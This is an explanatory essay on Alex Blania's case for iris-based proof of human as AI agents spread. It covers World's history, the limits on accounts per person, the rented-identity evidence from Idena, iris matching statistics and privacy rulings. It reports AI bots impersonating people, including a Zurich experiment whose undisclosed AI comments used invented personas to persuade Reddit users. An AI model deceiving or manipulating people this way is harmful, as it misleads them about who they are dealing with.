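# Alex Blania's argument that the internet will need proof of personhood as AI agents multiply

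## Who Alex Blania is and how the case moved from a currency to AI

Alex Blania is a German technology executive who runs Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the identity network World and its iris-scanning device, the Orb. He argues that people online will soon be unable to tell AI agents (AI systems that carry out many steps on their own) from other people, so websites will need a way to check that an account belongs to one real person. He also claims that scanning irises is the way to do this, but the two claims can be judged separately. When the project became public in 2021, its stated purpose was to give everyone on Earth a share of a new currency.

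Blania took a double degree in physics and industrial engineering at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, researched deep learning and AI in quantum computing at Caltech, and left his studies for Tools for Humanity, according to *Alex Blania*, a biography published by the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* (May 2025) reported that Max Novendstern, an entrepreneur who had been discussing a global cryptocurrency with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, invited him to join by email in 2019. Blania started on the technical side and later became chief executive. According to Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026), he still held that post in October 2026, when he presented a tool for proving that people on Zoom calls are human.

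### Proof of personhood and the parts of World

Blania's company offers a form of proof of personhood, which is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account of that kind. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, define it as a system in which each person has a single, unique identity. They note that its promoters want to use it to trace where information comes from, pay out a basic income and let the public vote on how to govern AI.

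The hard part is verifying that each account belongs to a different person. A CAPTCHA, such as a puzzle that asks visitors to pick out traffic lights, tests whether someone is human, but one person can solve a thousand of them and open a thousand accounts. If a company gives $10 to every new account, that person collects $10,000. In an online poll, the same person can cast a thousand votes. This is called a Sybil attack, in which one operator runs many false identities in a system that assumes one per person.

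In Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, Molly White, who writes critically about the crypto industry, separates four questions that an identity system might answer: whether a user is human, whether they are a *unique* human, whether they meet some condition, such as being over 18, and whether they are a particular named person. World mainly tries to answer the first two and doesn't need anyone's name.

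World issues a credential called the World ID. To get one, a person stands in front of an Orb, a sphere about the size of a beach ball. Its sensors check for a living human, and its camera photographs the irises. Software turns the picture into a long string of digits, the iris code, which the system compares with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If there is no match, the person receives a World ID on their phone. They can then show a website that they hold one without showing which one, using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement true while revealing nothing else. Where the law allows, they also receive some WLD, the project's crypto token. TIME reported that this sign-up gift was worth about $42 in spring 2025.

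### The currency comes first, 2021–22

The press first reported on the project at the end of June 2021. Fortune (2021) traced the idea to universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, and to global redistribution of wealth. Altman and Blania believed that getting cryptocurrency to as many people as possible was one key to this.

The project formally launched in October under the name Worldcoin, after the company had raised $25 million at a valuation of $1 billion. VentureBeat reported the reasoning behind the project, which was that crypto was here to stay but had reached only about 3% of the world's population, and that a currency owned in common by billions of people could make opportunity more equal. Based on sign-up rates in its first trials, the company thought it might enrol more than a billion people within two years. The article identified Altman as head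 of OpenAI but did not include AI among the reasons for the project.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2021) explained in *Crypto project Worldcoin wants to give you coins* that the company required the scan in this version so that nobody could claim a share of the giveaway twice. Early recruits stood to receive coins worth between $10 and $200, depending on how soon they joined. The founders imagined that the same system might one day distribute a basic income to the whole world.

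Blania presented the project the same way in public the next spring. The podcast Epicenter, which interviewed him in March 2022, introduced Worldcoin as a young company that hoped to spread its cryptocurrency by giving it away, and the conversation turned to basic income. In April two long investigations criticised how the company had recruited its test users. Their headlines, which Tech Policy Press reproduces, give a fair idea of how outsiders understood the project. BuzzFeed News referred to a company that said it aimed to relieve global poverty, and MIT Technology Review to a promised basic income paid in cryptocurrency.

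BuzzFeed News had also seen internal documents, which led it to conclude instead that the true value of the field trials lay in the Orb. The Orb seemed to its reporters to be the core of the company's ambitions and more than a way to hand out coins. This was more than half a year before ChatGPT came out.

### AI moves up the list, 2023–25

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Blania later told TIME that most people, including Silicon Valley investors, had called the founders stupid or crazy, and that after ChatGPT "things suddenly started to make more and more sense to the external world".

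Worldcoin opened to the public on 24 July 2023 with a letter from its founders. *Introducing Worldcoin* (Blania and Altman, 2023) lists four hopes in one sentence: to increase economic opportunity, to tell humans from AI online while preserving privacy, to enable global democratic processes, and to "eventually show a potential path to AI-funded UBI". The economic aim still came first and telling humans from AI second, while basic income had moved to the end, qualified by "eventually" and "potential". The letter also now described the identity before the currency, which people would receive "simply for being human".

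Blania gave a fuller account late that year at the OpenAI Forum, an event series for the company's invited community. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, interviewed him, and OpenAI published the recording. When Brundage asked why Worldcoin exists, Blania gave two founding premises. The first was that artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, was going to happen, so somebody should build a way to share the resulting wealth with everyone. The second was that decentralised finance would give many people more freedom if it reached real scale, which it had not yet done.

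In the talk, Blania presented screening out bots as a use for what the company had built. He expected online services to want a "human gate" within about two years. After that, he hoped for public votes on how to govern AI, then trials of basic income, and eventually basic income worldwide. He acknowledged that Worldcoin could not fund a basic income, only distribute it. The money would have to come from elsewhere, for example from a company like OpenAI choosing to share part of its revenue with Worldcoin's users.

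He also now described the currency as a way to enrol people, whereas in 2021 the company had scanned people in order to hand out a currency. He said PayPal had spent $70 million to grow its first network of users, and that a new token could in principle pay for growth on the scale of billions of dollars. People in crypto had tried for years to make that work, he said, but had failed because they had no defence against Sybil attacks. That was his explanation for why the project needed proof of personhood and eventually the Orb, which he called the last thing the founders had planned to build. He had not given up the larger monetary ambition. Asked what outrageous success would look like, he said the craziest outcome he could imagine was Worldcoin as a kind of digital reserve currency.

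By April 2024, the product was a way to verify that someone is human. OODAloop (2024) compared the World ID to a digital passport that people could use to attest that they were "human and not a bot or AI system", and mentioned the tokens as a reward for the scan. When CNN interviewed Blania, then 30, the long-range plan was still for the network's digital IDs to become the basis for a basic income. In October 2024, the company shortened the name Worldcoin to World.

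Blania next set aside the promise of a basic income. He told TIME in 2025 that he had recently "made the decision to stop talking" about it at Tools for Humanity. He called it one potential answer and said that giving people access to the latest AI models was another. Altman had been moving toward a similar idea he called universal basic compute, in which people would get a share of powerful AI instead of a share of the profits. Blania did not say that the plan had been abandoned, and TIME gives no reason for his decision. An earlier remark at the OpenAI Forum may explain it. He said there that outside rooms like that one, the idea reminds people of political arguments over redistribution and "rubs people a little bit the wrong way".

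### From "personhood" to "human"

Blania now leads his pitch with AI agents. In April 2026 he appeared on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with the firm's co-founder, Ben Horowitz. StationLM's *Alex Blania on Proof of Human and Building World's Identity Network* (2026) contains a machine transcript. Blania began by dividing what a person may meet online into humans, agents acting on behalf of a human, and agents acting for nobody in particular. Nobody used the term "basic income", though Horowitz spoke at length about how badly governments send money to citizens.

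He also explained why the company no longer says "proof of personhood". He said it had used the phrase for a long time before the team realized that "at some point, AIs will have personhood too". He recounted, as a funny story, that some people from OpenAI had warned him the public would come to hate him for denying personhood to AIs. So the company switched to "proof of human". The new name avoids the problem because an AI might one day count as a person in law or morals but would still not be a human being. The requirements for the credential changed little. On the podcast, Blania defined proof of human as each individual having one account on a platform, or a limited number, and remaining in control of it.

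On his telling, the market caught up in two steps. ChatGPT made AI real to the platforms he was courting, but they still regarded bots that pass for people as a problem some years off. The second step was the arrival of Clawdbot, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers, and Moltbook, a social network where the users are AI agents. After that, he said, many more of them got in touch. (The transcription software rendered the two names as "Claude Botts and Moldbook", which makes the remark look as if it were about Anthropic's Claude.)

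### Whether this was a pivot

White thought the project was opportunistic as early as the week of its 2023 launch. She wrote in Citation Needed that it had at first seemed mostly concerned with redistributing wealth, and then, at the height of the crypto boom, with bringing new users into crypto and solving crypto's Sybil problem. When AI became the dominant trend and Altman became its public face, she wrote, Worldcoin "pivoted to the more AI-focused story". She suggested that readers check back in a month or two to see whether the problem Worldcoin claimed to solve had changed again.

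Blania says the project was based on expectations about AI from the start. On the podcast he recalled that, years before ChatGPT, the founders assumed AIs would eventually pass the Turing test and roam the internet pursuing their own goals. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. The host asked how far the first pitch to investors differed from what the company became, and the answer was that it was "pretty much exactly the same". The transcript in StationLM does not label its speakers, but the wording suggests that Horowitz said this and Blania agreed.

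TIME's account of a 2019 conversation between Altman and Blania gives some independent support for this. According to TIME, Altman said he was certain that smarter-than-human AI was inevitable and would soon mean that nobody could assume anything online came from a human. He also said he was certain that crypto would be a massive force for change and that a crypto network's value depended on its scale. If the account is accurate, Blania heard the premise of his current argument before he joined.

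But two of those three convictions are about crypto, and the account dates from 2025, when the one about AI already looked prescient. Horowitz is not neutral either, since his firm led an early funding round and has bought WLD. He also remembers Blania bringing the Orb to a meeting before the pandemic, which does not fit easily with Blania's statement at the OpenAI Forum that the project spent its first year working out which approach to take.

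Blania's own statements from 2023 are harder to reconcile with the later account. The two founding premises he gave Brundage were about sharing wealth and spreading decentralised finance, and neither involved machines that pass for people. He has also changed his explanation for rejecting an alternative to biometrics, in which people vouch for each other online. In 2026 he said the team had dismissed this almost immediately because AI would learn to do it too. In the OpenAI recording he says the team built versions of all the main options, and that vouching schemes break as soon as people can make money by cheating them. He raised the AI objection later in that talk, when Brundage asked him about someone else's proposal.

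White's account is sound as a history of what the company told the public, although her first two phases overlapped so much that Fortune and VentureBeat each reported a different one within four months. Her stronger suggestion, that the founders took up AI because it was fashionable, goes beyond the evidence. AI seems to have been part of the plan from the beginning, chiefly as a technology that would create enormous wealth and put people out of work. The risk that AI would impersonate people became the main argument once ChatGPT had made it easy to believe, though the founders may well have discussed it in private before then. Blania mentions a two- or three-page description of the idea that Altman wrote at the outset, which would be better evidence than anyone's memory of the meetings.

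The change of emphasis weakens Blania's claim to have seen all this coming, which he uses to persuade people to trust his forecasts about agents. It does not make his present argument wrong, because a check that admits each person once does the same job for a giveaway as for a social network. The BuzzFeed reporters had noticed in 2022 that the check was the valuable part.

The coin still brings in money. In May 2025 a subsidiary of the World Foundation, the network's nonprofit steward, sold $135 million of WLD to buyers led by Andreessen Horowitz and Bain Capital Crypto, according to Biometric Update's *World raises $135M to support expansion*. In July 2026 the World Foundation (2026) announced another sale, for an initial $52.5 million. Dina (2026) reported in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the investment firm Pantera Capital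 led the buyers, who may not resell for a year, and that the foundation presented the deal as a way to expand World ID. In October 2026 Torpey observed that the company now talks less about the coin, which was trading about 95% below its peak.

The foundation wants the network to eventually support itself through fees from the applications that use it, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*. A quarter of all WLD tokens are set aside for the company's backers and staff, including Blania, who told TIME that he was "really excited to make a lot of money".

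## Why Blania thinks platforms must verify people instead of detecting bots

Blania's case against bot detection starts from the founders' early assumption that an AI will eventually be able to do anything a person can do purely through a screen. On the Andreessen Horowitz podcast in April 2026, he applied this assumption to the signs websites look for in a genuine user, such as an account that is several years old and posts regularly. An AI can keep an account on GitHub, where programmers share code, and comment there like anyone else. It can also vouch for five other AIs as people it knows, according to the transcript in StationLM.

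He also thinks the platforms are failing to keep up with bots. He said one person is probably sending out hundreds of thousands of AIs on X while the company tries to block them, perhaps by the million each day. Better models make the bots harder to detect, and falling costs let the operator replace those the platform removes. In early 2026 he called fighting the bots "a lost cause", as quoted in Sourcery's *Inside Sam Altman's "Proof of Human" Co. 'Tools for Humanity'*. He concluded that every human on these platforms would need some form of proof of human.

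Blania worries about one person opening 500,000 accounts, because users can then no longer tell how many people are behind what they see. He doesn't object to AI-written text as such. He told the technology talk show TBPN on 2 February 2026 that he expects AI to help with most of what people write online, according to a summary in TBPN Digest. Platforms tolerate some bots because a bot's reply can bring a real user back to look at more adverts. But once users realise they have been arguing with software, they leave, and the advertisers lose their audience.

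In the same interview, he described a range of behaviour between human and bot. At one end are scripts that reply to every post, and at the other are people who paste AI drafts into LinkedIn. In between are people who do just enough to pass a check and then flood the site with generated material. A platform that detects bots has to decide where in that range to draw the line, whereas a limit on accounts per person applies equally across the range.

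The limit also has to hold after the first scan, or someone could verify once and sell the account. On the podcast Blania compared the first scan to getting a passport and later checks to showing it. For these checks, World's Orb sends a signed photograph of the person's face to their phone, which can later compare it with a new picture. Blania conceded that this doesn't work well on old Android phones, where an attacker can feed a deepfake straight into the camera stream. Owners of those phones might have to return to an Orb a couple of times a year.

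Blania then describes the check as infrastructure. His rule of thumb is that it matters wherever people go online mainly to deal with other people. Tinder was already testing it in Japan, where verified users get a badge. On video calls, a deepfake of a fund manager could ask a colleague to wire money. Gamers who play for stakes don't want to lose to software, and advertisers don't want to pay for videos played on racks of phones. The podcast also covered elections, though Horowitz seems to have made that point, with Blania agreeing. World's *Private Proof of Human* (2026), a long paper the company published in March, states the same conclusion in its title and calls the technology critical infrastructure for humanity.

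### The evidence from Reddit and Moltbook

As evidence that AI can pass for a person and persuade people better than one, Blania cites an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Over about four months from late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary users. They measured success by the number of "deltas", which posters award to comments that change their minds. For some comments, a second AI model first guessed the poster's age, sex and politics from their Reddit history. TIME reported that the AI comments were up to six times more successful than human ones.

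The researchers did not tell the users or moderators about the study until they had finished. Some accounts used invented personal histories, including a rape survivor's and a trauma counsellor's. The moderators complained to the university, whose ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. The team apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They then decided not to publish the study.

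The result supports Blania's first step, at least for short written arguments. It is much weaker evidence about bots in large numbers, because the researchers ran a small set of accounts and checked the comments before posting them, and their readers had come to the forum asking to be persuaded. A limit on accounts also wouldn't have prevented the experiment. Seventeen hundred comments in four months is about 15 a day, which a few researchers could have posted from one verified account each.

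Blania takes his numbers from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that went viral at the end of January 2026. TBPN Digest says one developer apparently registered 500,000 accounts there. The Daily Wire identified him as Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at the security company Wiz, and put the site's total at 1.5 million. Nagli was testing the site's defences and found that it set no limit on how fast anyone could register. He told Fortune that he could have registered a million agents in minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*).

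Wiz found about 17,000 humans behind the 1.5 million agents. Fortune (2026) reported an average of 88 agents per person, but Nagli's own accounts inflate that number. Without them, the average is still about 59.

Moltbook is a clear example of what Blania fears, because its account total was a very poor measure of interest in the site. It also illustrates his point about staying in control of an account. Wiz found that a single key in the site's code gave access to the credentials of around 1.5 million agents, so an attacker could have posted as any of the popular ones.

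But Moltbook invited bots in and had almost no defences, so its failure doesn't show whether X's or Reddit's defences can be fixed. Slower registration alone would have stopped Nagli's loop. Humans were also posing as AI on Moltbook, a problem World ID doesn't address. Nagli wrote that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

### People, agents with a sponsor and agents on their own

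Blania separates agents that act for someone from agents that act for nobody in particular. This distinction leaves room for a personal assistant that books a restaurant, which a ban on all AI would block along with spam bots. Through delegation, a verified person authorises an agent to act in their name. He expects most people to have one or several agents and to grant each certain rights, such as posting to an Instagram account. Instagram would then decide whether to allow it.

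The company had this in mind by 2025, when its product chief, Tiago Sada, told TIME that World ID could easily be delegated to an agent. It released a working test version, AgentKit, on 17 March 2026. In its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *World and Coinbase Turn AI Agents Into Trusted Shoppers*, World pointed out that most websites block automated traffic, which stops useful assistants as well as malicious bots. AgentKit works with x402, a system from Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets agents pay for what they use, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*.

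Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how the search company uses the tool. A person with a World ID first registers their agent's crypto wallet in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain. When the agent requests a search without an account, Exa responds with a request for payment and a short challenge. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet and sends it back. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous identifier for the human behind the agent. If that human has free searches left this month, the agent gets its results.

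Exa gives each person 100 free searches a month, however many agents they run. Someone with 10,000 agents must divide the 100 searches among them, and after that the agents pay. This applies Blania's limit on accounts to software, and it works well because Exa doesn't need to know whether a visitor is human. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents, gives agents with a valid proof a "Verified" browser instead of the standard one.

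By late June 2026, people could connect their World ID to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, Unchained reported. In October, World launched tools for banks that combine agent verification with checks that a living person is present, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

A service learns only that some verified person registered the agent, though it can also count everything that person's agents do. It doesn't learn who the person is, whether they know what the agent is doing now, or whether they would approve. If the agent misbehaves, the service can block all of that person's agents, but it can't bill them for the damage.

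The registration may also remain in place after the person stops paying attention. Biometric Update reported that researchers who have set out requirements for such credentials want them to expire or require regular renewal, and want nobody to be able to link their uses. World's instructions for AgentKit, reposted by SkillsMP, ask people to register only once per wallet. If an agent shows the same wallet to two services, they can also easily match their records of it.

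A service also can't use the credential to sort its visitors into Blania's three groups. A valid proof identifies an agent with a sponsor, but a visitor without one could be an agent acting alone, an agent whose owner hasn't verified with an Orb, or a person who hasn't done so. By Blania's count, World had verified 18 million people by April 2026, so almost everyone online is still unverified.

A person and their agent are also hard to tell apart, because anyone can let an AI write under their own account. TIME noted that a World ID doesn't show whether AI produced a given post. Even if everyone had one, social media might still fill up with generated text, images and video.

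### Hired people and rented identities

Even with a limit on accounts per person, an attacker can also pay people for theirs. The best evidence on this comes from Idena, a small blockchain network that gave each verified person one account, one vote and one share of its rewards. Ohlhaver and colleagues followed it from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022.

Idena used puzzles instead of biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all its members logged on at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed pictures that formed a story in one order but made no sense in another. Because everyone took the test at once, hardly anyone could keep more than one account. No bots got in during the period studied.

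Instead, operators paid people to take the test. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take it for cash, and an Indonesian operator later turned out to have over 1,400 paid accounts. The operators kept the private keys, the secret codes that control an account, and collected the rewards. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and the distribution of nearly half the rewards. The three largest together had about 19% of the accounts.

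An account typically earned only $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every few weeks. But the median hourly wage was an estimated $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator could pay workers the local rate and still keep most of the reward.

Some of this is inference. The paper reports signs that an outsider held the keys to accounts in all 31 of the largest pools, such as many accounts making the same transaction at once. Operators who admitted paying people ran only about 14% of the network. The paper treats the rest as controlled accounts partly because nobody in them complained publicly, as customers of a normal service occasionally would. One author is also a founder of Idena, but that gives him little reason to exaggerate how badly its first design failed.

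The study is a problem for Blania's argument because Idena already had his second safeguard. Members had to prove themselves again every few weeks, and the network locked up part of their earnings to make buying an account a bad deal. This discouraged sales, but operators responded by paying members regularly instead of buying their accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues expect the same elsewhere once outright sales become difficult. They also cite reports of a Chinese black market in World credentials from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an alleged price of $30 for a World ID.

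Blania accepts that someone could hire a room full of verified people to post AI-written junk. He replied on TBPN that the number of people in the room still limits the attack, which makes it far less damaging than a farm of agents that runs itself. World's 2026 paper calls this "human-bounded", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*.

An attacker who wanted as many accounts as Nagli registered on Moltbook would need 500,000 people if the platform allowed one account per person, or 25,000 if it allowed twenty. Twenty is realistic for a weak check, because Blania said that Face Check, World's version for an ordinary phone camera, might let one person make 10 or 20 accounts. Nobody has published a reliable rental price, so the table uses the low and high ends of Idena's rewards and the alleged price of a World ID.

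| Accounts allowed per person | People needed | At $2 each | At $14 each | At $30 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | $1 million | $7 million | $15 million |
| 20 | 25,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 | $750,000 |

Even the cheapest of these costs far more than running a script for a few minutes, and the attacker would still have to find and manage 25,000 people. Idena's record supports Blania's argument. After more than two years, its 23 largest operators had around 6,000 accounts in all, an average of fewer than 300 each.

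On Idena, 6,000 accounts were enough to capture nearly half of the rewards. They didn't capture the votes, because the network had by then limited each pool to a single vote, and members outside the pools used their majority to change the rules. An attacker who wants to swing a neighbourhood poll or fake a wave of complaints about a small business may need only 1,000 accounts. At twenty accounts and $14 per person, that would take 50 people and $700. The limit on accounts per person keeps large platforms from being swamped, but it protects small groups and close votes much less.

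Verification also limits the number of accounts but not what each one does. A hired person can hand a verified account to an AI that posts all day, unless the platform also restricts posting or requires repeated checks. Frequent checks would make hiring more expensive, since the attacker would have to pay people to stay on call, but they would also annoy honest users.

### How far the argument reaches

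The case for limiting how many accounts each person can have is stronger than the claim that fighting bots is hopeless, and doesn't depend on it. If a platform catches 99% of fake accounts, someone who opens 500,000 still has 5,000 left and can try again the next day for almost no money. A limit therefore helps even when nearly every bot is detectable. The platform will still want detectors to find verified accounts that someone has rented.

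A joining fee would also make accounts scarce. At $2 per account, the same attacker would pay $1 million for 500,000 accounts, as much as renting 500,000 people at $2 each. A fee doesn't work for a vote or a giveaway, because a rich person could buy extra accounts to get more votes or a larger share, and it would keep out some poor people. It might be enough for a site whose main problem is spam.

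Blania's argument is much weaker when he finally extends it from social media to the whole internet, because the services he lists need different things. An employee on a video call needs to know that the face on the screen belongs to their boss, but a swindler posing as the boss is also a unique human and can hold a valid World ID. Dating apps have the same problem, which is why Blania also wants to match Tinder users' profile pictures to their World IDs. In online games, a verified player can let an AI take over halfway through a match. An election has to admit only citizens, and Horowitz complained on the podcast that governments can't tell who is a citizen. Proof of uniqueness is enough for a social feed, an online poll or a free trial like Exa's. For the other services, World has to add more checks, and each of those needs its own justification.

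Even where uniqueness matters, several issuers could provide it. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines credentials from trusted authorities with credentials that people issue to one another. Someone enrolled with five issuers might get five accounts on a site that accepted them all, but Blania allows for "a limited number" per person. If each person had five accounts, the attacker in the table would need 100,000 people.

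A single credential that works everywhere also helps attackers, because anyone who rents 25,000 identities can use them on every platform that accepts them. The cost of attacking each platform therefore falls as more platforms accept the credential.

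## Why Blania chose iris scans, and the objections to them

Blania chose irises by ruling out the alternatives. On the Andreessen Horowitz podcast, he discussed vouching, government IDs and faces, and dismissed vouching because AIs can vouch for one another.

Blania prefers not to have governments control the check, and an ordinary ID check also tells a website who its user is. He also objected in Blockworks' *Proving ‘Humanness’ Is No Easy Task on the Internet* that "most countries just don't have a great identity system". Singapore has an excellent one, he said on the podcast, but that barely helps Meta, which has 3 billion users all over the world.

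The coverage objection is the stronger of the two, because World itself has built a way to use government IDs anonymously. It accepts documents with a readable chip and checks them for duplicates without revealing who holds them. Blania said in the StationLM transcript that platforms could use this option but hardly any did, which he attributed to the stigma of government IDs.

Face ID makes a one-to-one check, comparing the user with their own earlier picture. A uniqueness system has to make a one-to-many check, comparing each new person with everyone already enrolled. In *Private Proof of Human*, World warns that without uniqueness, AI agents could use "human farms", a kind of call centre whose workers pass human checks for them around the clock. One worker could do this for any number of accounts. The company also claims that checking uniqueness by face would eventually exclude billions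 of people.

World also claims in the paper that a well-designed proof of human reduces surveillance because platforms no longer need to monitor people so closely. This depends on platforms cutting back their monitoring, and they would still have a reason to watch verified accounts, since people can rent those out.

### The one-to-many calculation

Suppose a system has enrolled N people and has a false match rate of f, the chance that a single comparison wrongly treats two different people as the same. A new, honest person gets through one comparison with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, they get through all N with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance that the system wrongly rejects them as a duplicate is therefore:

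1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in a million and 10 million people have enrolled, the system has a 99.995% chance of wrongly rejecting the newcomer. If f is one in a trillion and all 8 billion people on Earth have enrolled, the chance is about 0.8%. That is tolerable for one person, but enrolling everyone with the same f would still produce about 32 million wrongful rejections.

Both rates correspond to World's early planning. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of part of the project's white paper, gives one in a million as a cautious early estimate for matching a single iris outdoors. If the system calls someone a duplicate only when both irises match, and the two eyes are independent, the rate is one in a million squared, or one in a trillion. According to the white paper, the system would break down at a few million users if a match on either eye were enough to call someone a duplicate.

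Requiring both eyes to match makes cheating easier, because someone trying to enrol twice succeeds if the system misses just one eye. The cautious estimate assumed a miss rate of 0.5% per eye, so about 1% of second attempts would succeed. An algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had a miss rate of 4.5% per eye, which would let about 9% of second attempts through. World reported that its own software came close to a much better published miss rate of 0.014% per eye.

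In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who invented iris codes, gives one false match in 1,000 as a good benchmark for faces. He bases this on tests published between 2016 and 2018. FaceTec, a company that sells face recognition, reports far better results. Its *3D Face Matching Whitepaper* (2022) includes a setting with one false match in 50 million, at which the software fails to recognise about 0.2% of genuine users.

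The table applies the formula to these rates. The last row uses Daugman's estimate for two irises at a strict setting.

| Method and false match rate | Chance of wrongful rejection with 10 million enrolled | With 50 million | With 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Face, 1 in 50 million | 18% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| One iris, 1 in 1 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
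| Two irises, 1 in 1 trillion | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.8% |
| Two irises, 1 in 10^20 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Blania said that faces "hit a wall" after tens of millions of users. That fits well with FaceTec's figure, but on Daugman's benchmark the limit would be around a thousand users. FaceTec's figure is also better than World's cautious estimate for one iris, though the two come from different conditions. Irises have the advantage partly because each person has two, with almost unrelated patterns.

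The other advantage is how much irises vary. Software compares two iris codes by calculating the proportion of digits that differ. Codes from different eyes differ in about half their digits, as if each were decided by a coin toss. Neighbouring digits are related, so Daugman treats a code of 2,048 digits as about 245 independent tosses. The chance of getting fewer than 30% heads in 245 tosses is below one in a billion. Software can accept a match when a poor photograph makes 30% of the digits differ, and still almost never confuse two people.

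The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested this prediction with 1.2 trillion comparisons between two groups with no people in common. At the 30% threshold, Daugman's theory predicted one false match in 1.1 billion, and NIST measured one in 2 billion. At 28%, the measured rate was worse than predicted, at one in 40 billion instead of one in 92 billion. At 29%, each eye has a false match rate of about one in 10 billion, and Daugman multiplies the rates for the two eyes to get one in 10^20.

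An operator can also lower the threshold as the database grows. The University of Cambridge's *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, a page on Daugman's method, explains that lowering the threshold by one percentage point cuts false matches nearly tenfold. The formula above holds f fixed, so it overstates the risk of false matches in a system that makes this adjustment. However, a lower threshold also causes the system to miss more people who have enrolled before.

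The errors don't fall evenly across ethnic groups. Daugman found that iris patterns contain as much randomness as about 225 to 265 coin tosses, depending on the group, with a West African sample near the bottom at 228. With one eye and a 28% threshold, a system could enrol about a million people at the top of that range before any two were likely to match, but only 134,000 at the bottom. Using both eyes provides ample capacity in either case. Face recognition has a worse problem with identical twins, who make up about 1% of people. Daugman cites NIST tests in which it failed completely to tell them apart, whereas their irises differ as much as strangers' do.

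The calculation supports Blania's choice of irises for a single worldwide register, but a smaller issuer may not need them. At FaceTec's one-in-50-million rate, a register of a million people would wrongly reject only 2% of newcomers. The calculation also doesn't show that a private company or an Orb is necessary. India's national ID programme has already checked 1.4 billion people for duplicates using irises and fingerprints.

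According to the identity company Dock, Ajay Patel of World has described the Orb as a "trusted camera" that signs its pictures and is harder to compromise than a phone. He prefers irises to fingerprints and DNA because people leave those behind wherever they go.

### From the Orb to a website

Before the scan, World's app creates a private key and a matching public key, and the private key stays on the phone. Several sensors in the Orb rule out a picture on a screen, and software checks that the person is live and isn't wearing patterned contact lenses. The Orb photographs the irises partly in infrared light, computes the iris code and splits it into pieces, which it sends to different computers.

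These computers then use multi-party computation, which lets them work out an answer together without any of them having the whole code. A simple version would store the number 7 as 52, −31 and −14 on three computers. Each piece alone reveals nothing about the number, but the three add up to 7. If the computers store a second number in the same way, each can add its own two pieces, and the three results will add up to the sum of the two numbers. Comparing iris codes takes more steps than addition, but the codes stay in pieces throughout. Biometric Update reported that Patel described the question World puts to the computers as "have you seen this code before?"

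If the answer is no, World adds the person's public key, but not the iris code, to a list on a blockchain. When the person later visits a website, their phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds the private key for an entry on the list, without revealing which one. The phone also sends a number that stays the same for that person on that site but differs on every other site. The site can use this number to refuse a second account or enforce a ban, but two sites can't match their users by comparing numbers.

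None of this shows that the person who visited the Orb still has the phone. World relies on later face checks for that, so it uses the iris for enrolment and a face and a phone afterwards. A deepfake can fool old Android phones, so Blania suggests that their owners make repeat visits to an Orb. Those visits would be hardest on people who live far from one.

### Whether people can delete their codes

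TIME found in 2025 that people who sign up can't fully delete the codes derived from their irises. The company said that people who deleted their codes could enrol again, so the system could no longer guarantee that each person enrols only once. It also considers the split codes anonymous, which would mean no personal data remain to delete.

The data protection authority in Bavaria (BayLDA), where World has its European headquarters, had already rejected both arguments in December 2024. It ordered the project to let people erase their data, get their explicit consent for some uses and delete some existing records. BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024) adds that the company intended to appeal. The order's deadlines begin only when the decision becomes final, and no court appears to have published a ruling on the appeal.

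In its full decision, the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025) also reprimands the project for storing iris codes as plain text until May 2024. Its main concern is that the project kept people's codes after enrolment and compared them with those of everyone who signed up later. People had agreed to a comparison with the existing database when they signed up, but not to the storage and later comparisons, for which the project relied on its own "legitimate interest".

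The project argued that it had no names to go with the codes and could no longer reassemble the pieces. The regulator answered that the pieces are meant for checking whether a particular person has enrolled before, and are used for this every day. It therefore counted them as personal data whether or not anyone can reassemble them. It also doubted the project's claim that it could not reassemble them, because the two companies holding the pieces had to follow the Worldcoin Foundation's instructions and both used Amazon's cloud.

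On uniqueness, the regulator pointed out that people who delete their code also give up their World ID, so they never hold two at once, even if they enrol again and get a new one. Deletion could still help someone banned by a website return with a new ID. The regulator suggested asking the connected websites about bans before deleting a code, and keeping it only if the person is banned.

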